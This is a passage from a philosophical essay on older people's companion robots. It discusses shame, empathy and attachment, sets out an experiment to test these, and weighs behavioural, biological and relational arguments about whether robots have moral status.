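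There is a little more evidence about guilt and shame at harming a robot. Oberlender and Erel mention a 2007 experiment by Bartneck and colleagues in which participants used a hammer to destroy a robot they had interacted with. Those whose robot had seemed intelligent reported guilt and shame. In a more recent experiment by Wieringa and colleagues, people felt guiltier after destroying a robot than after destroying an unresponsive object. If such feelings depend on how much of a mind the robot seems to have, and people attribute more of a mind to a robot as they get to know it, attachment might increase the shame of letting it down. That would support both the audience and the split hypotheses, but this inference combines results from different robots and people, and none of the participants had lived with the robot they destroyed.

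### A tool in the bathroom or a companion

Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, argue that a robot can be better than a human carer for an older person's dignity in the bathroom. They define social dignity as the kind that depends on how people treat one another, unlike inherent dignity, which everyone has and cannot lose. They divide social dignity into dignity-of-self, a person's self-respect, and dignity-in-relation, the respect others convey to her.

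Felber and colleagues observe that adults normally wash, dress and use the toilet alone, and that being alone is part of what makes these activities dignified. A human helper intrudes on this privacy, whereas someone who uses a robot is using a tool to do what she once did by herself, so her dignity-of-self is better protected. But they think people should usually still help with meals, hairdressing and medical examinations, because contact with others is a valuable part of those activities.

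If the benefit comes from the robot being a tool, it should shrink once the woman regards the robot as company. Felber and colleagues come close to saying this when they recommend that robots for private tasks should not look human, because people feel more observed by human-like machines. Yet in their conclusion they encourage engineers to build "specific social robots" for the same tasks, which is hard to reconcile with that advice. They also suggest that people can have respectful and pleasant relationships with robots, much as they can with dogs. On their account, then, the robot's company might support the woman's dignity at breakfast but threaten it in the bath.

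Whether attachment threatens the advantage of a tool depends on which hypothesis is right. On the audience hypothesis, she loses that advantage as she grows attached, and might eventually prefer a nurse she doesn't know. On the familiarity and split hypotheses, she may become so used to the companion's presence that she is as comfortable with it as she was with the mechanical arm, when nobody was there.

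Felber and colleagues assume that people would rather have a machine than a person for private tasks, but survey results are mixed. For *Don't Stand so Close to Me*, Lotz, Calero Valdez and Ziefle (2023) surveyed 294 people online about receiving various kinds of care. Overall, respondents accepted robots as readily as human carers, but the more intimate and shameful they considered a task, the more likely they were to prefer the robot. In several earlier surveys, however, older adults did not want robots to help with personal care, though some of these surveys had as few as 21 participants.

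*Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels* may explain part of the disagreement. In interviews, 385 people in Hong Kong, aged 65 to 99 and with no experience of robots, imagined a robot that could do household and care tasks as well as a human. They then rated 48 tasks from 1 (only a human should help) to 5 (only a robot should). The 197 people who could manage basic activities such as bathing and dressing alone preferred human help for all seven personal care tasks. Those who needed help were more open to robots, and on average preferred them for bathing, walking and brushing their teeth. Some of the differences between the groups were very large, with an eta squared of up to 0.52.

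One possible explanation is that people who need help bathing know how embarrassing human help can be. The researchers suggest another, that many of them may not have enough people to help them. Someone who would otherwise go unwashed may choose a robot without thinking it more dignified than human help. The researchers also suggest that older people in Hong Kong might lose face by relying on robots for intimate care, because the culture expects families to look after their parents. They could feel ashamed in front of neighbours and relatives about who is caring for them, even if they were completely at ease with the robot.

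Unlike all these respondents, the woman in the bath would be choosing between machines she knows. Suppose her daughter offers to bring back the old mechanical arm for washing and leave the companion in the hall until her mother is dressed. If the woman accepts with relief, she may have come to mind the companion's presence, as the audience hypothesis predicts. If she doesn't care which machine washes her, familiarity is the simpler explanation. If she insists on the companion but asks her daughter to stop it from mentioning her sister, that fits the split hypothesis. Her choice would be weak evidence at best, since she might reject the arm because its sponge is rough, or keep the companion because she likes to talk in the bath.

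### Shame about being attached

The woman may also be ashamed of loving a robot, which could affect what she tells researchers about her other feelings. Some philosophers have given reasons for such shame. According to Yamazaki and colleagues, Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that people can benefit significantly from robot pets only if they delude themselves about what the pets are, which he called sentimentality "of a morally deplorable sort". The psychologist Sherry Turkle and her colleagues expressed milder unease about parents and grandparents saying "I love you" to a robot that says it back. Other critics worry that giving an old person a toy-like robot means treating that person as a child.

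An owner may worry that her neighbours accept these criticisms even if she does not. Their opinion of her may depend on why she has the robot. Riddoch showed 31 people videos of an animal-shaped robot called MiRo behaving like a dog, and held focus groups about it. In these discussions, the purpose of such a robot influenced how people might see its user. An owner might find it easier to mention a robot that reminds her to take her tablets than one that keeps her company, even if both are the same machine.

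She may also be ashamed of what the robot implies about her family. Felber and colleagues think having a robot carer need not be humiliating if a person has chosen it over a human one. If she had no choice, she may feel that other people have abandoned her to a machine. She could feel this even if she is fond of the robot, and might play down her fondness so that she doesn't seem to have accepted the arrangement. But Felber and colleagues also point out that people nickname their phones and talk to their computers without anyone thinking less of them, so this kind of shame may fade as robots become more common.

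Such shame could bias research. An owner who says she was embarrassed when her robot saw her naked has to admit that she treats it as somebody. Owners who feel foolish about this may report no embarrassment, and the results will then appear to support the familiarity hypothesis. Shame at letting a robot down is even harder to admit, so any study that relies on questionnaires puts the split and audience hypotheses at a disadvantage. The most ashamed owners may not volunteer for research.

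People who received a robot from researchers may have the opposite incentive, to please the researchers by saying how much they miss the robot. Oberlender and Erel acknowledge that their students might have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. In Hong Kong, researchers recruited people in public places and questioned them face to face, which may have discouraged some from saying that they would like a robot to bathe them, or that they had nobody else to do it. Anonymous questionnaires would reduce both problems, and so would observing whether people cover themselves.

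### An experiment to separate the hypotheses

Comparing owners with strangers would not distinguish between the hypotheses, because owners differ from strangers in both attachment and familiarity, and people who buy companion robots may be unusual to begin with. A better experiment would randomly assign older volunteers to three groups for six months. The first group would live with a companion robot that remembers their conversations and greets them each morning. The second group's robot would have the same body and voice, do the same chores and spend as much time near them, but talk only about the chores. The third group would have no robot at home.

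At the end of the six months, every participant would face two situations with a robot of the same model. The two groups with robots at home would use their own, while the third group would use one they had met only once, a week earlier. In the first situation, the robot would help the participant undress and wash, with a screen available. The researchers would record whether and how soon each participant used the screen, without filming them. In the second, the robot would ask about a promise the participant had made to it the week before. The promise would be one that many people would have failed to keep, such as writing in a diary every day. Before either situation, the researchers would show participants that the robot was offline and not recording.

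| Hypothesis | Undressing | The broken promise |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Both groups with a robot at home are less embarrassed than the third group, and about equally so | Both groups with a robot at home are less ashamed than the third group |
| Audience | The companion group is the most embarrassed | The companion group is the most ashamed |
| Split | The companion group is the least embarrassed | The companion group is the most ashamed |

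Afterwards, participants would rate the robot's agency and answer separate anonymous questions about embarrassment in front of the robot, shame about themselves, guilt about the promise, and feeling foolish for minding what a machine thinks. If the companion group felt guiltier than the others but no more ashamed, the robot would have become something they felt they had let down, something like the dog waiting for its walk, rather than an audience.

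To test empathy, the researchers could have the robot cry out as its arm catches on a door, and compare the three groups' reactions. They would also need to check that people had become attached to the companion robots, for example by taking every robot away for a week after the tests and asking people how much they missed it. Some people in the chores group would probably grow fond of their robots too, as people do with robotic vacuum cleaners. The researchers could then compare people by how attached they had become, but attachment would not be randomly assigned, and lonelier people might be both more attached and more easily ashamed.

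It would also help if some members of the companion group washed with an identical robot that had no memory of them. If they were as relaxed with it as with their own, they had probably just got used to undressing in front of that kind of machine. If they used the screen, their ease with their own robot would have depended on their history with it.

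## Feelings as evidence that a robot has moral status

Suppose researchers ran this experiment and found that people felt more empathy for robots they were attached to than strangers did, and more shame at letting them down. One owner might say that after living with her robot she can simply tell it has feelings, and that she would wrong it by trading it in. She would be treating her emotions as evidence of a status the robot already has. Her argument has five steps:

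1. People who are attached to a robot feel empathy or shame toward it.
2. Empathy presents the robot as able to suffer, and shame presents it as able to judge.
3. How something strikes us emotionally is some evidence of what it is like.
4. Whatever can suffer has moral status.
5. These feelings are therefore some evidence that the robot has moral status.

Feeling shame before a robot is not evidence that the robot has moral status, because something can judge a person without being able to suffer. Empathy could still be evidence, and so could guilt when the person thinks of the robot as her victim.

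Few philosophers would dispute that whatever can suffer has moral status. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, notes that people commonly regard sentience, the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experience, as enough for moral status. He distinguishes sentience from consciousness, having any experience at all. For example, someone can see a white wall without finding it pleasant or unpleasant. A robot that had only neutral experiences like this would be conscious but unable to suffer, so its moral status could not be based on suffering.

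### Feeling without believing

People who become attached to machines seem to feel guilty toward them. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, cite a study of Replika, a companion chatbot. Some users felt guilty about its "death" when they deleted the app, and others about not giving it enough emotional support.

But many people who feel attached to a chatbot do not believe it has a mind. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30 people. Participants described deep attachments but denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities such as sentience. If feelings are evidence of a mind, these users either overlooked the evidence or thought something else outweighed it.

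Peters allows that a user may sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it, which suggests an implicit attitude at odds with her stated belief. He also lists ten attitudes that the words "it is conscious" may express, from a company's strategic pretence to delusion. A user who says this may be joining in with an online community, or imagining that the chatbot is conscious because this makes the conversation more enjoyable. She may also assume that it is conscious as a precaution, without judging that it is.

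An emotion can present something in a way that the person does not believe. Someone on a glass floor high above a street may be terrified, and her fear presents the drop as dangerous even though she knows the glass will hold. Similarly, a woman's wince could present a robot as suffering even though she considers it a machine. But if Schmetkamp's comparison with fictional characters is right, the wince may only present the robot as a character in pain. Then it would not even seem to the woman that the robot itself was suffering, and the argument would fail at its second step.

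The glass floor example also casts doubt on the third step. Her fear is not evidence that the floor is unsafe, because she would be just as frightened on a safe one.

### Which machines people think it is wrong to harm

People's moral responses to machines would be better evidence of moral status if they followed signs of suffering than if they followed, say, good manners. Ladak and colleagues tested what influences these responses in a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between descriptions whose features vary at random. They showed 13 pairs of imaginary artificial beings to 1,163 people in the United States and asked which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each participant saw seven of eleven features.

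The table shows how much some of these features increased a being's chance of being chosen. It compares having a feature "to a great extent" with not having it at all, except for the body, which the researchers compared with having no body.

| Feature of the artificial being | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
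| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Has a complex program for deciding what to do | 9.1 |

Participants were also 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to choose a being made for companionship than one made for entertainment, business or scientific experiments.

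Of the features on this list, trying to avoid damage most resembles a response to pain, but acting on moral judgments had almost twice the effect. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see artificial intelligence as a threat and therefore extend moral consideration to machines that seem well disposed toward humans. If so, a companion robot could gain its owner's concern by being kind to her, but that kindness would be little evidence of whether it can be hurt.

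Emotion expression also had a large effect, and participants may have taken it as a sign of real emotion. The researchers described behaviour rather than feelings so that people who think machines cannot feel could still answer. Participants had to choose one being from each pair even if they thought neither could be wronged, so the results show which features matter relative to others, not how many people think a robot has moral status.

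In the 2025 study *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, people rated existing artificial systems, animals and objects on moral patiency (how far others can wrong them) and moral agency (how far they can act rightly or wrongly). Every artificial system scored above a rock but below an ant on patiency, while a self-driving Tesla scored about as high as a chimpanzee on agency. People seem much more willing to hold a machine responsible than to think they could wrong it.

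By contrast, Peters cites two surveys, from 2024 and 2025, in which most participants said that ChatGPT was conscious, whereas most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is. Some participants may have given the answer they thought was expected. Others may have believed that ChatGPT was conscious without thinking it could suffer.

There is less evidence on whether closeness changes these judgments. Manoli and colleagues found that Replika users generally perceived AI more positively than ChatGPT users, who were more cautious. Everyone in the survey had used one of the chatbots for more than three hours a week for at least a month. But people who choose a companion chatbot may already have been more favourable toward machines, and someone who already believes a machine has a mind may find it easier to grow close to it. In Laban and colleagues' study, the same participants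 attributed slightly more experience to Pepper with each conversation. Even if closeness makes people attribute more feeling to a machine, it may be making them better at recognising feeling or just more willing to attribute it.

### Feelings that designers produce either way

Companies have good commercial reasons to make machines that people feel for. Peters points out that Replika's owners advertise it as an "empathetic friend" but state on a help page that it is not sentient. Hyodol's makers wrote the robot's line about waiting all day. In *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, Smids (2020) cites Sherry Turkle's view that robots "push our Darwinian buttons". People respond to a robot as a social being when it makes eye contact and follows their movements, even shortly after hearing how it works.

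The main objection to treating these feelings as evidence is that a robot's design may make people feel empathy whether or not the robot can suffer. If it does, their empathy is almost no evidence about whether the robot can suffer.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a robot of a certain kind can feel. Among 10,000 such robots, 100 could feel and 9,900 could not. If people felt empathy for 90% of the robots that could feel and 80% of those that could not, they would feel it for 90 of the first group and 7,920 of the second. Knowing that a robot aroused empathy would then raise the probability that it can feel from 1% to about 1.1% (90 out of 8,010).

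Empathy would be much better evidence if people felt it for only 10% of the robots that could not feel. They would then empathize with 90 robots that could feel and 990 that could not, so the probability that a robot they empathized with could feel would rise to about 8.3%.

By Bayes' theorem, the new odds that the robot can feel are the original odds, here 1 to 99, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how likely the empathy is if the robot can feel, divided by how likely it is if the robot cannot. It is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, in the first calculation and 0.9/0.1, or 9, in the second. A ratio of exactly 1 would leave the odds unchanged, as with the fear on the glass floor.

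Empathy for a companion robot seems to be weak evidence that it has moral status, because people often empathize with machines that almost certainly feel nothing. Hardly anyone thinks that Frank, a robotic insect, could suffer, yet people hesitated to hit it. Nobody knows how people would respond to a robot that could feel, because nobody has identified one. If such a robot were housed in a plain metal box, people might feel nothing for it.

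An owner's attachment probably makes her empathy weaker evidence than a visitor's, because she is likely to wince whether or not the robot can feel. Suppose attachment raises the chance of empathy to 98% if the robot can feel and 96% if it cannot. The ratio falls to about 1.02, and her empathy leaves the probability that the robot can feel at almost exactly 1%. It would be more informative if she felt nothing when the robot cried out. On the same figures, that would be twice as likely if the robot could not feel, and the probability would fall to about 0.5%.

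Ladak and colleagues report a proposal by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza that AI systems should evoke reactions that reflect their moral status. If every manufacturer followed it, an owner's empathy would be good evidence that a robot has moral status. But manufacturers would first need another way to find out which robots have it, and the owner would be relying on their judgment.

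### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, it is right to give the robot the same status. He calls this theory ethical behaviourism.

Danaher can accept that a dog has moral status because it can suffer, rather than because of how it behaves. His argument is about how we know that it can suffer. We never observe a dog's pain directly, but we see it yelp and shrink from whatever hurt it, and we consider that sufficient evidence. If a robot behaves the same way in similar circumstances, then to be consistent, we must either draw the same conclusion about the robot or stop relying on such behaviour in the dog's case. Danaher thinks that if we looked for better evidence, we would only find more behaviour, in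 a broad sense that includes observable brain activity.

Danaher applies this even to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings who act exactly like people but have no experiences. He says we should treat a zombie as we would anyone else, because nobody could have strong enough evidence that it was a zombie to outweigh its behaviour.

Ethical behaviourism treats a robot's conduct, rather than the observer's feelings about it, as evidence of moral status. Whether people pity or adore a robot therefore doesn't determine whether it passes Danaher's test. Danaher imagines a friend who limps into the office complaining of a sore leg. If the friend is jumping up and down the next day and has mentioned the pain to nobody else, he was probably faking. Danaher wants people to check robots for the same kind of consistency, and warns that they may otherwise reach unwarranted conclusions.

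By this standard, one cry from a robot whose arm has caught in a door is weak evidence. It also matters whether the robot protects the arm afterwards, and whether it avoids the door or gives up something it usually seeks in order to stay away from it. Danaher does not say that existing robots would meet the standard. He thinks it might be low, perhaps the behaviour of a chicken or a mouse, because excluding a being that deserves moral concern is worse than including one that does not.

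### Design and biology as evidence

Smids accepts that we infer pain from behaviour, but he thinks we do so by looking for the best explanation. When a kicked dog screams, the best explanation is that it feels pain. When a robot dog screams, Smids considers it far more plausible that its makers designed it to simulate pain. We have no idea how to build a robot dog that feels pain, and the pain would add nothing to its outward performance.

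Danaher had already answered a similar objection from the philosopher Michael Hauskeller by pointing out that people also plan and breed animals, that genetic engineering may one day shape children, and that none of this would deprive the animals or children of moral status. This does not answer Smids, who agrees that a designed being could have moral status. Smids objects that the robot's design explains its scream so well that the scream is no longer evidence of pain. Breeding does not weaken a dog's scream as evidence, because breeders did not add the scream to an animal that felt nothing.

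A robot's behaviour is harder to interpret when the robot has learned it. Danaher notes that machine learning may produce robots that do not serve any end their makers clearly intended. If nobody programmed a robot to protect its arm, its makers' design is a weaker explanation for why it does so. But a robot that talks using a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing about pain, so its complaints may be imitations that no designer specifically planned.

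The two also disagree about biology. Danaher imagines someone who discovers that her spouse of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based body. He says it would be cruel to deny the spouse moral status because of what they are made of. Smids can accept this, because he uses biology only as evidence. Dogs have nerves and brains like ours, inherited from common ancestors, and this supports the inference from a dog's scream to its pain. A robot dog lacks this support. The alien lacks it too, but nobody built the alien to make a spouse feel loved. The example is convincing partly because the alien's affectionate behavior can't be explained by such a design, as a companion robot's could be.

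Smids also argues that Danaher cannot stay neutral about what gives a being moral status. Sweating is human behaviour, but we disregard it when we assess a robot because we already think that moral status depends on something else, such as sentience. In a later paper, *What Matters for Moral Status*, Danaher accepts that he cannot be strictly neutral, but maintains that behaviour will provide the evidence whichever mental property turns out to matter. He also accepts that people use other kinds of evidence, but considers them less reliable.

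Another critic would look at how a robot processes information. Shevlin (2021), in *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?*, considers several criteria, including intuitive judgments, and prefers one he calls cognitive equivalence. A robot would qualify to the extent that it shares cognitive mechanisms with humans or with animals that have moral status. As Danaher recounts it, Shevlin worries that an engineer could build a machine that performs the behaviours a behavioural test requires and does little else. He also imagines a sea slug that has no central nervous system but behaves as though in pain because of simple mechanisms in its skin. Most people would hesitate to conclude that it suffers.

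Danaher replies that people can game any test, for example by controlling their breathing to beat a lie detector, and that the remedy is to use many different criteria and keep updating them. As for the slug, he points out that some people with hydrocephalus behave fairly normally despite lacking brain structures that most people have, and that nobody should doubt their moral status. Besides, scientists learned what parts of the brain do by observing behaviour, for example in people with brain damage.

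This last reply shows that the science began with behaviour, but it does not follow that behaviour must always decide the question. Doctors learned what an X-ray shadow means by comparing X-rays with patients' symptoms, and they can now use an X-ray to reject a patient's account of an injury. Similarly, knowledge of mechanisms that we first gained by studying animals' behaviour could give us reason to doubt what a robot's behaviour suggests. Danaher is right that consistent and varied behaviour is much better evidence than a person's feeling toward a robot, but such behaviour is least convincing as proof in machines that companies build to be loved.

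### Bryson on the cost of a mistake

The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson thinks it is a mistake to ascribe moral status to robots, and one of her papers is titled "Robots should be slaves". When Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a human-like face, in 2017, Bryson called this insulting, according to Danaher, because the country did not recognise the full rights of many human beings, particularly women and migrant workers. Danaher also reports that deception is a prominent worry in her arguments against building person-like robots, since manufacturers can copy the signs of a mind without creating one.

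Smids also draws on Bryson to point out that adults and children may care for a robot with time and energy they could have given to other people. The woman in the bathing case might put off visiting her sister because she does not want to leave her robot alone. If the robot feels nothing, her sister misses a visit and the robot does not benefit from her staying home.

Danaher answers some of the reasons behind such views. People own robots and make them to serve human purposes, but they also own animals and once owned other people, and ownership did not show that either lacked moral status. This is a good reply to the argument from ownership, but it does not answer the argument from cost, which would apply even if ownership were irrelevant.

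However, the consequences of being wrong affect how sure we should be before we make sacrifices for a robot. They are not evidence about whether it can suffer. At a probability of 1.1%, the woman could reasonably refrain from kicking her robot for fun, since she loses nothing by refraining. She would need much better evidence before she risked her life for it or neglected her sister. Bryson's worry is therefore strongest where caring about robots takes something from people, and weaker where it only requires them not to be cruel.

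### What an owner might know

A dog's owner often knows things about it that a stranger does not. She may realise that its hip hurts because it is slow to get up, while a visitor sees only a calm dog. Could the owner of a companion robot also learn things about it that a stranger would miss?

A dog's owner already has good reason to believe that dogs feel pain, and years with her own dog help her tell when it is in pain and how badly. A robot's owner may become equally good at reading her robot, and know from a certain whimper that its battery is low. But she can learn what each sound means without learning whether the robot feels anything when it makes that sound.

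One wince is weak evidence, and the many other times she has winced for her robot add little, because the winces are not independent. If the robot's voice and face made her wince the first time, they will probably make her wince again, whether or not it feels anything. Forty visitors who winced at the same cry would add little for the same reason. If forty winces were independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, they would raise the probability from 1% to about 53%.

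Long acquaintance is more useful for the checking Danaher recommends. The owner sees the robot on ordinary days, in situations its makers may not have foreseen. She might find that it cries out whenever anything touches a certain sensor, even a towel, and never protects the part that was supposedly hurt. This would cast doubt on the robot's pain, as seeing a limping friend jump up and down would cast doubt on his. A stranger who heard only one cry would have missed it. Or she might find that the robot has learned to keep its arm away from the door, even when it takes no notice of her. This would be better evidence of pain than her wince, though a simple program for avoiding damage could produce the same behaviour.

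A companion robot may adapt to its owner, as Moflin does. If it learns which sounds make her pick it up, it will get better at arousing her concern whether or not it feels anything, so her concern will become weaker evidence that it has feelings the longer they live together. Dogs also learn to whine for attention, but an owner who suspects her dog of exaggerating still has its nervous system as a reason to think it can suffer.

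The owner can describe to someone else whatever she learns by watching her robot. She could keep a diary of when it protects its arm, and an engineer who had never seen the robot could compare the diary with its program. Her fondness may have made her watch more closely than the engineer would have, but it may also have made her remember the days when the robot seemed hurt and forget the rest. The engineer might find that the robot's cry plays whenever the current in a motor passes a set limit, something the owner had not learned in two years of living with it.

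## The view that relationships confer moral status

Suppose a woman pities a robot that cries out, and an engineer correctly tells her that it does so only because a motor is drawing too much current. If her pity mattered only as evidence of pain, there would be little reason left to think that she could wrong the robot. On the relational view, however, the engineer's explanation does not settle the matter, because a robot's moral status depends on its part in people's lives, whatever is happening inside it.

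The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel are the best-known defenders of this view. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) argue that people start treating something as though it matters while living with it, and only afterwards credit it with properties that seem to justify this. Most people assume the opposite order, in which we first find out what something is and then work out how to treat it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh add that people help to create moral status through what they say, as well as recognising it. This is a strong claim, and a more cautious relationist could claim only that relationships reveal a status that is already there.

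### Doubts about properties

Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, opposes the argument that a being has moral status because it can suffer and whatever can suffer has moral status. He doubts both premises, because nobody can directly observe another being's capacity to suffer and there is no "Book of Values" that lists which properties matter. People have also been badly wrong about moral standing before, for instance when they denied it to slaves.

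Gunkel adds that philosophers cannot agree on what the relevant properties are. Barrow, in *Thinking unwise*, gives autonomy as an example. On one definition, an agent is autonomous if it can change its state without directly responding to anything, which an alarm clock can arguably do. On another, it must also perceive its surroundings and learn from experience.

Even if philosophers settled these questions, Coeckelbergh thinks they would still have to explain why people treat robots in ways that don't match their beliefs about them. The owner of a Paro seal may know that it is a machine and still take care not to drop it. Someone who accepts the standard reasoning can only remind her that it is a machine, as if she were childish or ignorant.

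That would be a poor answer to an owner who already knows. But her behaviour does not show that Paro has moral status, since she might be responding to it as she would to a character in a story. Uncertainty about whether something has a property also does not show that the property is irrelevant. A walker who cannot tell whether a mushroom is poisonous does not conclude that its toxicity depends on her relationship with it. Likewise, people who disagree about whether fish feel pain are disagreeing about fish, not about their relationships with them.

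### Status that has to grow

Coeckelbergh argues that people can regard a robot as mattering only against a shared background of language and habit, which he calls a "form of life", a term borrowed from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A woman may call her robot "he" while an engineer calls it "it", but neither of them invented these ways of speaking. Their language already contains words such as "machine", "pet" and "companion". Their culture and religion may encourage them to see a spirit in objects, or to laugh at the idea. In a nursing home, the staff may approve of a resident's relationship with a robot or condemn it.

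In his view, nobody sees the robot without some such background. "Mere machine" describes how it appears in a laboratory, and that description does not automatically take priority over how it appears at home. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh point out that Coeckelbergh's 2010 account already included properties, as they appear to people within their social surroundings. The robot's gentleness can therefore count, but as something the woman experiences, not as a hidden fact about its program.

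Coeckelbergh does not claim that today's robots have moral status, and he doubts that relationships with robots will ever become fully ethical. He also disagrees with Gunkel's description of moral thinking as deciding whom or what to include in the moral community. He thinks that people can only partly influence its boundaries, and that a robot's standing would have to come from changes in how people live and speak.

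One of Coeckelbergh's examples resembles the bathing case. The French philosopher Jacques Derrida wrote about feeling ashamed when he stood naked in front of his cat. Donna Haraway, who studies relations between humans and animals, thought it a pity that he wrote so much about his nakedness and so little about how he and the cat greeted each other. Coeckelbergh wonders whether someone who had really "met her robot", as people say of owners and their dogs, would still feel any shame in front of it.

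If she would not, shame would fade as the relationship deepened, much as the familiarity hypothesis predicts for embarrassment. The robot with the best claim to moral status on the relational view might then cause its owner the least shame. Relationists therefore have no reason to treat an owner's blushing as a sign that the robot has moral status.

Coeckelbergh also mentions what the philosopher Günther Anders called "promethean shame", the shame people may feel about their vulnerable bodies beside a machine that seems invulnerable. The woman could feel this in front of the faceless mechanical arm too, because she only has to compare herself with it, and nobody has to judge her.

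### Responding before knowing

Gunkel starts from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics comes before ontology, the study of what things are. For Levinas, when I meet another person, her face appeals to me to take responsibility for her before I have classified her or examined her properties. He applied this only to human beings, but Gunkel extends it to animals and machines. Barrow quotes Gunkel as saying that "anything might take on a face".

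If the woman hears a cry from the hall at night, she gets out of bed before she knows whether it came from her daughter, a cat or the robot. Gunkel is right that her response comes first, and she would be at fault if she lay there waiting for proof of consciousness. But at that point she may only be obliged to go and look, because what she should do next depends on what she finds. She should call an ambulance if her daughter has fallen, but if the robot's battery is low, she can put it on its charger and go back to bed.

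Sven Nyholm makes a similar point in a passage that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote. He agrees that people do not usually decide how to treat someone by first listing her properties, but he denies that this makes mental properties unimportant to how they should treat her. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that we only have access to how things appear to us, and that we project onto a thing whatever we think it is in itself. This answer seems too strong. The woman may have projected pain onto the robot, but the engineer who traced its cry to a motor current did not project the current, and what he learned should affect how she interprets the cry.

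### What one owner's feelings can do

On the relational view, the woman's pity matters as part of how she relates to the robot, rather than as evidence of its inner properties. In pitying it, she encounters it as more than a thing. *Why Care About Robots?* (Coeckelbergh, 2018) describes an art installation, *La Cour des Miracles*, in which metal structures groan as though in pain. Visitors know that these are machines and may still feel for them, but they have no accepted way to talk about the experience because their society classes machines as things. Such feelings conflict with that classification and might eventually change it.

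Coeckelbergh, following the philosopher John Searle, compares moral standing with money. A banknote counts as money because people collectively treat it as money. On this account moral status also depends on collective treatment, so one woman cannot give her robot moral status by loving it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that once moral status is a social fact, it does not depend on what individuals believe or want. The change would have to spread, perhaps through thousands of Hyodol users, their families and their welfare workers all coming to speak of the dolls as members of the household. Coeckelbergh expects such changes to be slow.

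On Coeckelbergh's account of social facts, the woman's two years of attachment seem to be too little to give her obligations to the robot. Gunkel's use of Levinas suggests a different answer. If the robot's face makes a moral appeal to whoever meets it, she could have obligations to it even if everyone else thought her foolish, and one encounter might be enough.

Coeckelbergh also thinks it may be better to respond to apparent suffering in case it is real, since we can never be certain about other beings. This is sensible advice, but anyone who follows it is treating real suffering as what matters, as the property view does.

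### Arguments that begin with emotion

Quick (2022), in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, gives empathy a more direct role. Quick argues that all empathy depends on the direct perception that Zahavi describes, as when people see sadness in a friend's face, and calls whatever a person perceives as having experiences an "experiencing Other". The argument has four premises:

1. What people feel for a robot is genuine, and of the same kind as what they feel for one another.
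2. Perceiving something as an experiencing Other is the same kind of experience whatever that thing really is.
3. When an action seems intentional, people perceive it as coming from an experiencing Other.
4. Whatever a person perceives as an experiencing Other is due moral consideration.

Quick concludes that anyone who empathises with a robot is treating it as having at least "minimal" moral standing. Sympathy involves more than empathy, since a sympathetic person feels for the robot, thinks its trouble is serious and not its own fault, and regards it or its suffering as important to her own life. An attached owner would meet the last condition more easily than a visitor.

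The first two premises are plausible. In a 2008 version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, Bartneck and Hu had participants give electric shocks to a robot. The participants showed compassion for it, though they went up to the maximum voltage. Their compassion may have been genuine even though the robot felt nothing.

The fourth premise is harder to accept. Quick supports it with the philosopher Max Scheler's account of brutality as disregarding another's experience despite perceiving it. Someone who really sees a person as a log and treats him as one is not brutal in this sense, although Quick considers this dehumanisation wrong too. A person who perceives a robot as suffering and ignores this would be brutal, and would also be rejecting part of her own experience.

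A feeling can be genuine even when it doesn't fit its object. A person may accurately report that a robot seems to her to be suffering when nothing is suffering. If she then treats the robot callously, she has an indirect reason to behave better, but it does not follow that she has wronged the robot.

Balle (2021), in *Empathic responses and moral status for social robots*, draws on the Danish theologian K. E. Løgstrup (1905–1981). Løgstrup valued spontaneous trust and compassion above good deeds that people do after deliberating. He called such spontaneous responses "sovereign expressions of life" and thought that, besides helping the recipient, they help the person who has them by freeing her from self-absorption. Balle argues that empathy with robots can be such an expression and can benefit the person who feels it in the same way, and that this is a reason to treat robots as moral patients.

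Balle accepts that people are mistaken when they attribute minds to today's robots, so his argument does not depend on the robots feeling anything. He also sets aside long-term relationships because he is interested in people's immediate response. A visitor's lunge to catch a falling robot would therefore support his argument as much as the owner's would.

His argument gives people a good reason not to suppress their compassion, but the benefit he describes goes to them, so this too is an indirect reason. Showing that the robot itself can be a victim would take a further argument. The benefit is also uncertain. A neighbour's troubles can draw the woman's attention away from herself because they are not about her. If a robot's makers wrote its troubles to hold her attention, as with the doll that waits at home all day, the robot might leave her as self-absorbed as before.

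The bioethicist Nancy Jecker makes the stronger claim that people can wrong a robot. On this view, an owner who abandons a companion robot might owe something to the robot as well as to her own character. Jecker, Atiure and Ajei (2022), in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, develop a relational account from ubuntu, an African philosophy that emphasises how people depend on one another. According to Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough?*, many philosophers in this tradition think that personhood is achieved, partly through relationships, and that robots could achieve it too. The woman's robot might then have begun to acquire a standing that the one in its box lacks. But human beings usually achieve personhood by taking part in relationships and caring how they go, and it is unclear whether a robot can take part or only be present.

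### Whether the view is relational enough

Puzio thinks that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel have not gone far enough. She calls their view an "as-if properties approach" because she thinks it still gives robots consideration only if they seem to have properties that people associate with humans, such as consciousness, whether or not they actually have them.

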